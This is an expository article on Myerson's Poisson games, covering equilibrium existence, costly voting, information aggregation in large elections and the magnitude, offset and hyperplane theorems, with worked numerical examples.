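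Myerson proved in 1994 that Poisson games have equilibria. The case of one type and two actions shows why. Suppose the expected number of citizens in the one-sided election is two, and each has a voting cost of 0.2 and votes with probability p. Voting is better than abstaining by 0.3 if p is 0, but worse by 0.132 if p is 1, because a citizen then expects two other votes. The difference between the two payoffs changes continuously with p, so it must be zero somewhere in between, here at p = 0.458, which is an equilibrium. If voting were no better than abstaining at p = 0, universal abstention would be an equilibrium, and if it were no worse at p = 1, universal voting would be one.

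For more types and actions, the proof uses Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Each strategy σ has a set of best responses, which are the strategies that give every type its highest payoff against σ. This set is never empty because there are finitely many actions. Any mixture of two best responses is also a best response. If expected payoffs change continuously with σ, then whenever a sequence of strategies approaches σ and best responses to them approach σ′, σ′ is a best response to σ. Kakutani's theorem then guarantees that some strategy is a best response to itself, which makes it an equilibrium.

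Continuity takes some care because the expected payoff is a sum over infinitely many possible action profiles. The probability that more than K people play does not depend on the strategy, and it shrinks to zero as K grows. Since payoffs are bounded, very large populations contribute almost nothing to the sum, and the rest is a finite sum of continuous terms. Without a bound, the sum might not exist. For example, if a player receives k! when k others play, the expected payoff is infinite whenever the expected number of players is at least one.

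### Splitting a type

The symmetry assumption may make the set of equilibria depend on how the modeller defines types. Players of the same type must use the same strategy. If types also included each person's birthday, people with different birthdays could use different strategies, which might create equilibria that the coarser model excludes.

In the election with two expected citizens and a voting cost of 0.2, the expected number of votes in equilibrium is 2 × 0.458 = 0.916. If the citizens are divided into those born on odd dates and those born on even dates, with one expected in each group, there is another equilibrium in which the even group abstains and each member of the odd group votes with probability 0.916. The two groups now behave differently, but the expected number of votes, the probability of every result and each citizen's expected payoff of 0.8 are the same as before.

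Myerson proved in 1998 that, in Poisson games generally, splitting a type into subtypes with identical payoffs leaves the equilibria unchanged except for how the subtypes share out the original type's behaviour. Given any equilibrium of the game with subtypes, suppose the original type plays the average of what its subtypes did, weighted by their probabilities. Average behaviour stays the same, so every expected payoff does too. The subtypes have the same payoffs and, by environmental equivalence, the same beliefs, so an action that was best for one of them was best for all. The average therefore mixes only best actions and is an equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, any equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium after the split if every subtype plays as the original type did.

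Finer descriptions, however many there are, therefore cannot produce new outcomes as long as the game remains a Poisson game. But if someone numbers the citizens who are present and tells each their own number, number 1 can vote while everyone else abstains, which gives number 1 a payoff of 0.8 and the others 1. The theorem doesn't apply here because at most one person has the number 1, whereas a Poisson number has no upper limit. The numbers also give the players identities, and the reason for symmetry was that they had none.

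### A costly election with two camps

In a 1994 working paper, Myerson applied the theory to a game in which voting itself lowers a citizen's payoff. Suppose one million citizens are expected, of whom 40 per cent support the left and 60 per cent the right. Each citizen gets 1 if their side wins and 0 if it loses, minus 0.05 if they vote. A coin toss settles a tie.

One more vote for the left matters in two cases. It can break a tie, which raises the left's chance of winning from 1/2 to 1, or it can create one when the left is a vote behind, which raises the chance from 0 to 1/2. In both cases the gain is 1/2. A left-wing citizen is therefore indifferent between voting and abstaining when

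2c = Pr(tie) + Pr(left one vote behind)

where c is the cost of voting and the probabilities refer to the other votes. The condition for the right has the same form, and Palfrey and Rosenthal used both for electorates of known size. With a known electorate, however, members of the two camps face different sets of other people. In the Poisson game they all use the same two independent counts, with mean λ for the left and μ for the right.

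The probability that the left is one vote behind is the sum over k of

e^(−λ−μ) λᵏ μᵏ⁺¹ / (k! (k + 1)!)

and the probability that the right is one vote behind is the sum over k of

e^(−λ−μ) λᵏ⁺¹ μᵏ / (k! (k + 1)!)

Each term in the first sum is μ/λ times the matching term in the second. If citizens in both camps are indifferent, the two sums must be equal, because the probability of a tie and the cost are the same for both camps, so λ = μ. The expected number of votes is therefore the same for each camp, even though one camp is 50% larger than the other.

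Call this common number m. The difference between the two counts then has a mean of zero and a variance of 2m. If m is not too small, a bell curve gives a probability of about 1/√(4πm) for a tie and about the same for being one vote behind. The indifference condition becomes

2c = 1/√(πm), or m = 1/(4πc²)

A cost of 0.05 gives m = 31.8. Adding up the exact Poisson probabilities gives 31.7, where the probability of a tie is 0.0502 and the probability of being one vote behind is 0.0498. The expected number of votes on each side is therefore about 32.

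The result does not depend on the size of the electorate. With a million expected citizens, about one in 12,600 left-wing citizens and one in 18,900 right-wing citizens vote. With 10,000 expected citizens, the figures are one in 126 and one in 189. The smaller camp's higher voting rate exactly offsets the other camp's larger numbers, so each side wins half the time.

These examples have no other equilibrium. If one camp expected fewer votes than the other, its members would gain more from voting than the other camp's members, because their side would be more likely to be one vote behind than one vote ahead. So if any members of the leading camp were willing to vote, everyone in the trailing camp would want to. The trailing camp cannot be the larger one, because with full turnout it would outvote the smaller camp. If the smaller camp trailed and voted in full, each side would expect thousands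 of votes, and the chance of casting a decisive vote would be too low to justify the cost of voting.

The result requires more than 32 expected members in each camp. If the left had only 20 and the right 60, all of the left would vote and the right would cast about 24 votes on average.

### The same cost with a known electorate

Much higher turnout is possible when everyone knows the exact number of citizens. Suppose 400 citizens are on the left and 600 are on the right, with the same cost of 0.05. Under Palfrey and Rosenthal's conditions, in one equilibrium 400 specific members of the right vote and each member of the left votes with probability (2c)^(1/399), or 0.994. About 798 of the 1,000 citizens vote, and the right wins 95 per cent of the time. In a Poisson game with the same expected numbers, about 63 citizens vote and each side is equally likely to win.

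Turnout again rises with the cost of voting when the electorate is known, but it falls in the Poisson game. There, doubling the cost from 0.05 to 0.1 reduces the expected votes on each side from 32 to 8.

This high-turnout equilibrium specifies which people vote, so the symmetry assumption alone would exclude it. Other high-turnout equilibria are symmetric. When two camps have the same known size, everyone voting is an equilibrium for any cost below 1/2, since a single abstention would lose the election for the abstainer's camp. According to Nöldeke and Peña (2016), Palfrey and Rosenthal conjectured that above a certain cost there are exactly two symmetric equilibria in which people randomise. The two voting probabilities would add up to 1, and as the camps grow, one would approach 0 and the other 1.

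For two camps of 500 and a cost of 0.05, the probabilities are about 0.07 and 0.93, giving about 34 or 466 expected votes on each side. The first figure is close to the Poisson result, but the second has no counterpart in the Poisson game. In a camp of known size, the number of votes varies only because people randomise. If each votes with probability q, the variance is 500q(1 − q), which is as small at 0.93 as at 0.07. When nearly everyone votes, the totals are predictable again, and a tie between equal camps is likely enough to justify voting. In the Poisson game, the variance of the number of votes equals its mean, so the totals keep getting harder to predict as turnout rises. If all the citizens voted in a Poisson game with 500 expected on each side, a vote would raise the chance of winning by only 0.013, about a quarter of the cost.

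The difference is just as clear in a tiny electorate. Palfrey and Rosenthal found eleven equilibria for three citizens on each side and a voting cost of 20/81, and they suspected there were more. A Poisson game with three expected citizens on each side and the same cost has one equilibrium, in which everybody votes with probability 0.38.

Uncertainty about the number of players thus removes the equilibria that had seemed to explain high turnout, and the Poisson game has no high-turnout equilibrium at ordinary voting costs. For half of an expected one million citizens to vote, m would have to be 250,000, and the formula then requires a voting cost of about 1/1,770 of the benefit. This calculation assumes that everyone has the same cost. If costs differ, the people with the lowest costs vote, and the two camps may expect different numbers of votes.

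## When taking part is evidence about the state of the world (1998–2022)

Players in a Poisson game know the expected number of players. But in many elections, turnout depends on something voters don't know. The state of the economy, for example, may affect both how many people vote and which policy is best for them. *Extended Poisson Games and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Myerson 1994) therefore lets the expected number of players and their payoffs depend on an unknown state of the world. *Games and Economic Behavior* published the paper in 1998.

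An extended Poisson game begins with a random draw of the state from a finite list, with probabilities that everyone knows. The number of players then follows a Poisson distribution whose mean may depend on the state. Each player independently draws a type from a distribution that may also depend on the state. Players know the rules and their own types, but not the state.

### What a participant learns about the state

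Suppose the mean number of players is 10 in one state and 30 in the other, and the two states are equally likely. Anyone who could take part is three times as likely to do so in the second state, so a participant gives that state a probability of 3/4. She expects 1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × 30 = 25 other players, while an outside observer expects 20 players in total.

If the participant and the observer both learned that the mean was 30, the participant would expect 30 others and the observer would expect 30 players. Environmental equivalence therefore holds within each state. It fails in the game as a whole because it requires a Poisson population, and a mixture of two Poisson distributions with different means is not Poisson. The mixture here has a mean of 20 and a variance of 120. Applying the size-biased rule to it also gives 25 others.

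The independent actions property fails for the same reason. If every player tosses a coin to choose left or right, the expected number of players on each side is five in the first state and 15 in the second. A large number on the left makes the second state more likely, and so also a large number on the right. The two numbers have a correlation of 0.71.

Participants of different types may also disagree about how likely each state is. Suppose that half the players are of type A in the first state, but only one in six in the second. The expected number of type A players is then five in both states, so a type A player learns nothing about the state from taking part and expects 20 others. The expected number of type B players is five in the first state and 25 in the second, so a type B player gives the second state a probability of 5/6 and expects about 27 others. In general, players should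 weight the prior probability of each state by the expected number of players of their own type in it.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Myerson used extended Poisson games to study a problem that the French mathematician Condorcet had posed in 1785. *Large elections with multiple alternatives* (Goertz and Maniquet, 2013) describes it in terms of a jury. All jurors want to convict a guilty defendant and acquit an innocent one, but each has only an imprecise private signal about guilt. Suppose the signals are independent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and jurors vote as their signals indicate. Condorcet showed that a majority vote is then more likely to be right than a single juror, and that its chance of being right approaches 1 as the jury grows. If each signal is right with probability 0.6, a majority vote is right with probability 0.75 among 11 jurors and 0.98 among 101.

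In 1996, David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks pointed out that voters who want the right decision may have reason to vote against their own signals. A vote matters only in a pivotal event, so voters should consider what would be best if that event occurred, and its occurrence would be evidence about the other voters' signals.

Suppose that A is the right choice in state α and B in state β, and that the states are equally likely. In α, 90 per cent of voters receive signal a, and in β 40 per cent do. The rest receive signal b. If 100 other people vote as their signals indicate, one more voter can change the result only if they split 50–50. On average, about 60 of them vote for B in β, but only about 10 do in α. An even split is therefore about 10²¹ times as likely in β as in α. Signal a favours α by only 9 to 4, so a voter who receives it should still vote for B.

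Everyone else with signal a has the same reason to vote for B. But if they all did, votes would no longer depend on signals, and a tie would not be evidence for β. Each voter's best choice therefore depends on how others use their signals, so finding it requires solving for an equilibrium.

### Myerson's jury theorem

Myerson proved that a large electorate can make the right choice in equilibrium even if expected turnout depends on the state. In *Information aggregation in Poisson elections*, Ekmekci and Lauermann (2022) restate the theorem and prove it directly. The model has two alternatives and two states, and all voters want the alternative that matches the state. Their signals are independent given the state. Everyone who takes part must vote, and a coin toss settles a tie.

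The signals can be weaker than Condorcet required. According to Goertz (2019), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Large Poisson Elections with Multiple Alternatives*, Myerson's result needs only some signal that is more common in one state than in the other. Suppose 90 per cent of voters receive signal a in state α and 60 per cent receive it in state β. This meets the condition, even though most voters in β have the wrong signal and A would win in both states if everyone voted as their signal indicated.

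Let the expected number of voters be 3,000 in α and 1,000 in β. Suppose that everyone with signal b votes for B, while those with signal a vote for A with probability s. The proof compares two values of s:

- If s is 5/9, the expected result is a tie in α, while B has two-thirds of the vote in β. A single vote is far more likely to be pivotal in α, so voters with signal a prefer A.
- If s is 5/6, the expected result is a tie in β, while A has three-quarters of the vote in α. A pivotal vote is now a sign of β, so the same voters prefer B.

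By continuity, voters with signal a are indifferent at some value of s in between. Voters with signal b have weaker evidence for α, so at that value they strictly prefer B, and this is an equilibrium. In the example, s is about 0.63, which gives A 57 per cent of the vote in α and B 62 per cent in β.

For any s between 5/9 and 5/6, the right alternative has more than half of the expected vote in each state. As the electorate grows, the equilibrium value of s does not approach either end of this range, because at either end a pivotal vote would be overwhelming evidence for one state. By the law of large numbers, the probability that the right alternative wins then approaches 1 in both states. Economists say that such equilibria aggregate information, meaning that the election result is the one voters would choose if they pooled all their signals.

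The general proof has the same steps: ranking signals by how strongly they favour α, then looking for a cutoff that separates votes for A from votes for B.

An earlier version of the paper, *Information Aggregation in Poisson-Elections* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2019), contains a shorter proof, which extends an argument that Andrew McLennan made in 1998 for electorates of known size. The strategy with the highest probability of a right choice must be an equilibrium, because if voters with some signal could gain by changing their votes, a small shift in their behaviour would raise that probability further. Some strategies choose correctly with a probability that approaches 1, so the best one must too.

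The strategy that is best under the prior probabilities is also an equilibrium among participants, even though they put extra weight on the state with more voters. This is because a change in how people with a given signal vote also affects more votes in that state. In the example, participation triples the odds of α, and the same change in behaviour affects three times as many people in α. Ekmekci and Lauermann point out that the argument fails if the aim is to maximise the total payoff of those who take part, because that total counts the larger state more heavily a second time.

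Myerson's theorem guarantees that a large electorate has at least one equilibrium that almost always leads to the right choice. It does not rule out other equilibria with bad results, and it gives no reason to think voters would settle on the good one.

### When turnout depends on the state

Ekmekci and Lauermann asked whether all equilibria aggregate information. In their model, the expected number of voters is n in state α and θn in state β, so θ measures how turnout depends on the state. Signals are continuous and never reveal the state with certainty. The strongest signals outweigh the prior, so someone deciding alone would choose A after the strongest signal for α and B after the strongest signal for β.

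If θ is 1, all equilibria aggregate information as n grows. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan had proved this in 2012 for elections with two possible signals. In the example, if 2,000 voters were expected in each state, two-thirds of those with signal a would vote for A, and the right alternative would get 60 per cent of the vote in either state.

When the number of voters is known, the corresponding theorem covers only symmetric equilibria that are responsive, meaning that votes depend on signals. It needs this restriction because 1,000 voters all choosing B, whatever their signals, is also an equilibrium, since no single vote can change the result. In a Poisson game, it is always possible that nobody else or only one other person votes, so a voter should consider which choice would be better in that event, even if everyone else ignores their signals.

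If θ is not 1, equilibria that aggregate information still exist, but so do responsive equilibria in which the alternative that suits the state with fewer voters wins in both states. Ekmekci and Lauermann attribute this to a "participation curse", meaning that a vote is more likely to be pivotal in a smaller electorate, other things being equal.

This effect is strong in the game with 10 or 30 expected players. Suppose that B is right in the smaller state and everyone else votes for B. A vote for A can matter only if at most one other person votes. The probability of this is about 1 in 2,000 when 10 others are expected and 1 in 345 billion when 30 are. Being pivotal is therefore evidence for the smaller state at odds of more than 100 million to 1, which far outweighs the 3 to 1 evidence for the larger state from taking part. Unless some signals are strong enough to reverse this, everybody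 votes for B.

Myerson had already noticed such unanimous equilibria. Ekmekci and Lauermann added bad equilibria in which votes still depend on signals. With 3,000 expected voters in α and 1,000 in β, the example has three equilibria:

| Probability that a voter with signal a votes for A | A's share of the vote in α | A's share of the vote in β | Winner in α | Winner in β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | B | B |
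| 0.37 | 33% | 22% | B | B |
| 0.63 | 57% | 38% | A | B |

In the second equilibrium, B's expected lead is 33 percentage points (about 990 votes) in α and 55 points (about 550 votes) in β. The narrower percentage lead makes a pivotal vote more likely in α, while the smaller electorate makes it more likely in β. These effects roughly cancel, so voters with signal a are willing to randomise even though B wins in both states.

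Even if β has only 1 per cent fewer expected voters than α, a unanimous vote for B is an equilibrium with as few as 43 expected voters in α. If signal a were 100 times as common in α as in β, that minimum would rise only to about 460. Ekmekci and Lauermann argue that so many things affect turnout that it would be an extraordinary coincidence for expected turnout to be the same in every state. This makes their negative result more relevant to real elections than the theorem for θ = 1.

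### Stability and abstention

A bad equilibrium matters less if a small disturbance would lead voters away from it. Ekmekci and Lauermann used a test that Mark Fey proposed in 1997. In this test, voters start close to an equilibrium and repeatedly adjust their choices to how the others are voting. The equilibrium is stable if this process leads back to it.

The second equilibrium in the table fails the test. If slightly more than 37 per cent of voters with signal a chose A, a pivotal vote would become a sign of α. More of these voters would then choose A, until they reached the good equilibrium. If slightly fewer chose A, their support for it would fall to zero. The unanimous equilibrium and the good one are both stable, so the test does not determine which to expect.

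When the strength of signals has an upper limit, as it does here, at least one unstable responsive equilibrium with the wrong result always exists. When signals can be arbitrarily strong, a unanimous vote for B is no longer an equilibrium, because someone with strong enough evidence for α will vote for A. But Ekmekci and Lauermann show that a large electorate then has a responsive equilibrium in which only voters with very strong evidence for α vote for A, and B still wins in both states. This equilibrium is stable if no others are immediately next to it.

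Allowing people to abstain does not remove the bad equilibria either. Ekmekci and Lauermann proved that they survive when signals can be arbitrarily strong. These equilibria depend on people with evidence for α voting for B. Krishna and Morgan had found that voters who are free to abstain never vote against their signals when there are two possible signals and expected turnout is the same in both states. In the 2019 version of Ekmekci and Lauermann's paper, however, the bad equilibria also exist with two possible signals, for all but one value of θ below 1. Voters with signal a may then randomise between A, B and staying at home if the difference in turnout is not too large.

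Turnout can also depend on the state through people's own decisions. In another example by Ekmekci and Lauermann, citizens vote on an economic reform, and the proportion who can vote at no cost depends on whether the reform is desirable. In a large electorate there is an equilibrium in which everyone with a positive cost stays at home, because a single vote is so unlikely to matter. The others then face the same problem as before, with different expected numbers of voters in the two states.

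A difference in turnout can also help voters who have no other information. In an example from the 2019 version, two states, α and β, are equally likely, with n voters in α and one in β. A participant gives α a probability of n/(n + 1). If everyone votes for A as a result, the outcome is right half the time. If each person instead votes for A with probability slightly above 1/2 and n is large, A almost always wins in α, while the single voter in β chooses B nearly half the time, so the outcome is right with probability close to 3/4.

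In these models, the winner of a large election is nearly certain once the state is fixed. Ekmekci and Lauermann acknowledge that real elections often surprise even professional forecasters. They report that their results remain broadly the same if a random share of voters always supports one side, as long as this adds only a little uncertainty.

### More than two alternatives

With more than two alternatives, the wrong one can win in equilibrium even if expected turnout is the same in every state. Goertz proved that at least one equilibrium aggregates information if each signal is more common in the state it indicates than in any other. Goertz also proved that, with two alternatives and the same expected turnout in both states, every equilibrium aggregates information unless all voters think the same state is more likely whatever their signal, but this result does not extend to three alternatives.

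Goertz and Maniquet give an example with three states, in each of which a different alternative is right. Voters gain nothing from replacing one wrong alternative with another. The three states are almost equally likely, with state 2 slightly more likely than state 3. If everyone votes as their signal indicates, the expected results are:

| State | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 | Alternative 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
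| 1 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 10% | 40% | 50% |

Alternative 1 loses in state 1, although it is the right choice there. This way of voting is still an equilibrium in a large electorate. In state 1, the close race is between two wrong alternatives, so its result doesn't matter to anyone. In states 2 and 3, the leading alternatives are only 10 percentage points apart and one of them is right. A vote is therefore much more likely to change the result for better or worse in these two states, and voters with signals 2 and 3 consider only those states.

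For alternative 1 to win in state 1, voters with signal 2 and voters with signal 3 would both have to give it some of their votes. If only voters with signal 2 did so, they would reduce the chance of the right result in state 2 and gain very little in state 1. Voters with signal 3 are in the same position. Neither group therefore has a reason to change its votes unless the other does too, even though everyone wants the same result.

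If the signal proportions in state 1 were 40, 30 and 30 per cent, the same way of voting would still be an equilibrium, and the right alternative would win in every state. Whether the equilibrium is good therefore depends on how many people receive the signal for the state that the others disregard.

Goertz describes inefficient equilibria as generic when there are more than two alternatives, meaning that they do not depend on special parameter values. The evidence comes mainly from examples. Goertz and Maniquet concede that if their numbers changed slightly, people might no longer vote exactly as their signals indicate. They argue that the coordination failure would remain, but they could not characterise all the equilibria of such elections.

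## The probability of rare events in large Poisson games (2000)

In the jury example with 3,000 expected voters in state α and 1,000 in state β, voters with signal a randomise between A and B in the good equilibrium. Because they are taking part and have received signal a, they consider α 4.5 times as likely as β. They are still willing to vote for B because a tie among the other votes is about 4.5 times as likely in β (roughly 31 in 10¹⁶) as in α (roughly 7 in 10¹⁶).

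A voter who is already at the polling station needs to know only the ratio of these probabilities, since doubling both would leave the better vote unchanged. Someone deciding whether to vote at all must also weigh the probabilities themselves against the cost of voting.

A computer can find such numbers for a particular election by adding up Poisson probabilities, but a proof about all large elections requires knowing how the probabilities behave as the expected number of players grows. Myerson introduced three theorems for this in *Large Poisson Games* (1997), which the *Journal of Economic Theory* published in 2000. The theorems give the rate at which a probability shrinks, the ratio between the probabilities of neighbouring events, and an estimate of the probability of events such as ties.

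### Infinitely many types

The paper also proves that equilibria exist when the set of types is compact and the set of actions is finite. A set is compact if every infinite sequence of its members has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. The numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, form a compact set, so a voting model can let the cost of voting be any number in that range. The basic definition of a Poisson game allows only a finite list of costs.

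Infinitely many types add little difficulty to proving that an equilibrium exists, because average behaviour is still a finite list of probabilities, one for each action. Each list determines the best actions for every type, and these best actions produce one or more new lists. By Kakutani's theorem, some list is among the new lists it produces, and that list gives an equilibrium.

Suppose that two citizens are expected in the one-sided election and that their voting costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4. If v votes are expected, one more vote is worth e⁻ᵛ/2, so citizens vote if their cost is lower. In equilibrium the cutoff is 0.192, and 48 per cent of citizens vote. Nobody has to randomise, except perhaps a citizen whose cost is exactly at the cutoff.

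### The magnitude theorem

The magnitude of an event is the limit of ln(probability)/n as n grows. An event with magnitude −0.01 has a probability that shrinks roughly like e^(−0.01n). Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023) explain in *Voter coordination in elections* that if one event has a lower magnitude than another, it becomes infinitely less likely than the other in a large electorate. Comparing magnitudes is therefore often enough to show which events voters should care about.

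To calculate a magnitude, start with a single action that λ players are expected to choose. Suppose that the actual number is θλ, so that θ is 1 if the number is as expected and 2 if it is twice as large. The logarithm of the Poisson probability is −λ + θλ log λ − log((θλ)!). For large numbers, log(k!) is close to k log k − k, and the expression simplifies to λψ(θ), where

ψ(θ) = θ(1 − log θ) − 1

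This function is zero at θ = 1 and negative everywhere else. It measures how unlikely a deviation is. Since ψ(0) = −1, ψ(1/2) = −0.153 and ψ(2) = −0.386, if 100 players are expected to choose an action, the exponent is −100 for nobody choosing it, about −15 for 50 players and about −39 for 200.

The numbers of players choosing different actions are independent, so the logarithms of their probabilities add up. For an action profile x, the sum divided by n is approximately

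the sum over all actions c of τ(c) ψ(x(c) / (nτ(c)))

where τ(c) is again the average probability of action c. The magnitude theorem states that the magnitude of an event is the limit of the largest value that this sum takes among the profiles in the event. Finding the magnitude therefore means searching for the least unlikely way in which the event can happen.

The other profiles in the event don't affect its magnitude because there are too few of them. The number that need to be counted grows only like a power of n. For example, an event with n² profiles is at most n² times as likely as its most likely profile. Counting the other profiles therefore adds at most log(n²)/n to the log probability divided by n, and this tends to zero.

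### The magnitude of a tie

Suppose that 1,000 votes are expected, 550 for the first candidate and 450 for the second. The two can tie at any number of votes, and the exponents for three of these results are:

| Result | First candidate's deviation | Second candidate's deviation | Total exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450–450 | −9.70 | 0 | −9.70 |
| 500–500 | −2.34 | −2.68 | −5.03 |
| 550–550 | 0 | −10.37 | −10.37 |

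Two moderate deviations are much less unlikely than one large one. To find the best division, let a and b be the expected vote shares, and suppose each candidate gets zn votes. The sum in the magnitude theorem becomes

2z − z log(z² / (ab)) − a − b

Its derivative with respect to z is −log(z²/(ab)), which is zero when z = √(ab). Substituting this value gives the magnitude of a tie:

2√(ab) − a − b = −(√a − √b)²

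With shares of 0.55 and 0.45, the magnitude is −0.00501, and the most likely ties are at about 497 votes each. Outcomes near the most likely one also account for almost all of the event's probability. In an example from Durand and colleagues, one candidate expects 40 per cent of the vote and another expects 20 per cent. If the two tie, each probably has about 28 per cent of the expected total vote, because √(0.4 × 0.2) is about 0.28.

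Because the number of voters can vary, candidates can tie with more or fewer votes each than half the expected turnout. This greatly affects the probability of a tie in a lopsided race. If 800 votes are expected for one candidate and 200 for the other, the likeliest tie is 400–400, with 200 fewer voters than expected. In an election with exactly 1,000 voters and the same expected shares, the only possible tie is 500–500. A tie is about six billion times as likely in the Poisson model, although both probabilities are far too small to matter in themselves. *Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2024) suggests that the Poisson model suits elections in which people can abstain, because the number of active voters varies.

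The magnitude formula also explains the two equilibria of the jury example in which votes depend on signals. Voters with signal a are willing to randomise only if a tie is not vastly more likely in one state than in the other, so the exponents for the two states must be nearly equal:

3,000(√a − √b)² = 1,000(√a′ − √b′)²

Here a and b are the vote shares in α, and a′ and b′ are those in β. If voters with signal a choose A with probability s, then a = 0.9s and a′ = 0.6s. The equation has two solutions in which some but not all of these voters choose A, s = 0.373 and s = 0.633. The exact equilibrium values, which also account for the 4.5 to 1 odds in favour of α, are about 0.372 and 0.634. As the electorate grows, even strong evidence from signals shifts the equilibrium less and less, because a tiny change in s offsets it.

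### The offset theorem

A tie and a result in which one candidate is a vote behind have the same magnitude, but their probabilities differ, and a voter needs both probabilities. The offset theorem gives the ratio between the probabilities of two events when adding or removing a fixed number of players at each action turns one event into the other.

For each action c, let φ(c) be the number of players who choose c in the likeliest outcomes of the original event, divided by the expected number nτ(c). This is the offset ratio of the action. If w(c) players are removed from each action, with negative numbers standing for additions, then in a large game

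Pr(new event) / Pr(original event) ≈ the product over all actions c of φ(c)^w(c)

For a single player, this holds because the Poisson probability of k − 1 is k/λ times the probability of k, and k/λ is the offset ratio. Removing a player from an action therefore makes the outcome less likely if the action already has fewer players than expected, and more likely if it has more. The theorem requires the expected number of players at the affected actions to grow without limit and their offset ratios to approach positive limits. Durand and colleagues point out that the ratios are sometimes not well defined, and they prove a version of the theorem that uses substitutes.

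In a tie, the first candidate has about n√(ab) votes instead of the expected na, so the offset ratio is √(b/a). Taking away one of these votes puts the candidate one vote behind, and therefore

Pr(first candidate one vote behind) / Pr(tie) ≈ √(b/a)

Adding a vote for the second candidate instead gives the same ratio. With shares of 0.55 and 0.45, the favourite is 0.905 times as likely to trail by one vote as to tie, while the other candidate is 1.106 times as likely.

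Since breaking a tie and creating one are worth the same, a vote for the second candidate is √(a/b), or 1.106, times as likely to affect the outcome as a vote for the first. Krishna and Morgan describe this as a kind of underdog effect in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (2012).

### The hyperplane theorem and the chance of a tie

When support is evenly split, the magnitude of a tie is zero, so the probability of a tie still shrinks, but more slowly than exponentially. To calculate that probability, one has to add up the probabilities of all the ways to tie.

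The hyperplane theorem applies to events whose outcomes are evenly spaced. All ties, for instance, can be reached from one of them by repeatedly adding or removing one vote for each candidate. Let y be the likeliest outcome in such an event and let w be the step between neighbouring outcomes. If every number in y that the step affects is large, then

Pr(event) ≈ Pr(y) × √(2π / S), where S is the sum over all actions c of w(c)² / y(c)

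The probabilities fall off on either side of y like a bell curve, and the square root is the curve's effective width. With several independent directions to step in, the determinant of a matrix built in the same way replaces S, and each further direction contributes another factor of √(2π).

For ties at around k votes each, S is 2/k, so the square root is √(πk). With 550 and 450 expected votes, the likeliest tie has a probability of about 2.1 in a million. The factor √(πk) is about 40, which gives a total probability of 8.4 in 100,000. In general,

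Pr(tie) ≈ e^(−n(√a − √b)²) / √(4πn√(ab))

Krishna and Morgan show that, for any fixed j, the probability that the first candidate is j votes behind is approximately the probability of a tie multiplied by (√(b/a))ʲ. In the approximation for a tie, the exponential comes from the magnitude theorem and the square root in the denominator comes from the hyperplane theorem. The factor (√(b/a))ʲ comes from the offset theorem.

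The large-electorate approximation is very accurate. *Group Incentives and Rational Voting* (2011) puts its error at around 0.0001 per cent when 100,000 voters are expected and support is evenly split, and at about 0.01 per cent when 1,000 are expected. The exact distribution of the difference between two independent Poisson vote totals is the Skellam distribution, which *The probability of casting a pivotal vote in an Instant Runoff Voting* (2022) uses to calculate pivot probabilities. The distribution's formula contains a Bessel function, a standard function that computers can evaluate.

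The probability of a tie depends on the expected number of votes as follows:

| Expected votes | Shares of 0.5 and 0.5 | Shares of 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.000084 |
| 10,000 | 0.0040 | 7 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| 100,000 | 0.0013 | 3 × 10⁻²²¹ |

In an even race, a tie is a tenth as likely when the electorate is 100 times as large. With the uneven shares, every additional 1,000 expected votes divides the probability of a tie by more than 150.

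*On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) writes the tie probability in terms of the expected number of votes n and the margin m, the difference between the two vote shares. For small margins, the probability is about e^(−nm²/2)/√(2πn). A margin of 1/√n reduces the chance of a tie to 61 per cent of its value in an even race, and at several times that margin a tie is very unlikely. With 10,000 expected votes, 1/√n is one percentage point, and with a million it is a tenth of a point.

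The very small probabilities in the table depend on everyone knowing the expected shares. Suppose instead that the first candidate's expected share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.45 and 0.65. The average is still 0.55, but the chance of a tie is about 1 in 400 with 1,000 expected votes and 1 in 4,000 with 10,000. This chance falls in proportion to 1/n instead of exponentially, because nearly all of it comes from cases in which the two candidates' expected shares are almost equal.

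### Ledyard's voting game

Myerson applied the theorems to a game that Ledyard had studied, in which voting is voluntary and costly. Krishna and Morgan analyse a general version of it. Each citizen supports candidate A or B and has a stake between 0 and 1, which is how much they value their candidate's victory. Each also has a voting cost, drawn independently of the number of citizens, their preferences and their stakes. Costs range from 0 to 1, and some citizens have costs arbitrarily close to zero.

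Citizens vote if their cost of voting is below their stake multiplied by the amount their vote raises their candidate's chance of winning. Citizens with higher stakes are therefore more likely to vote, but those with low stakes also vote if their cost is low enough. In every equilibrium, citizens with any given positive stake vote with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

Suppose 60 per cent of citizens support A, with a stake of 0.3 each, and 40 per cent support B, with a stake of 0.9 each. If everyone had to vote, A would almost certainly win a large election. But the average stake per citizen, counting supporters of the other candidate as zero, is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for A and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for B. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total benefit, would choose B.

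If voting costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected number of votes for each candidate is proportional to this average stake times the chance that a vote for that candidate matters. By the offset theorem, the second factor favours the candidate with fewer expected votes. Let R be B's expected votes divided by A's. Then

R = (0.36 / 0.18) × √(1/R)

so R raised to the power 3/2 is 2, and R is 1.59. The underdog effect narrows B's lead but cannot reverse it. If it did, A would be ahead, and a vote for B would be more likely to matter than a vote for A. Since B's supporters also have more at stake in total, B would then have to expect more votes, which is a contradiction.

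When the expected number of citizens is one million, A receives about 67 votes on average and B about 107, and B wins with probability 99.9 per cent. About one in 9,000 of A's supporters votes, compared with one in 3,800 of B's.

The tie formula shows how the total number of votes grows with the electorate. The last column of the table gives the result if the stake of B's supporters is 0.45, which makes the average stakes per citizen equal:

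| Expected citizens | Expected votes when B's average stake is twice A's | Expected votes when average stakes are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 59 | 127 |
| 1 million | 174 | 2,740 |
| 100 million | 316 | 59,100 |

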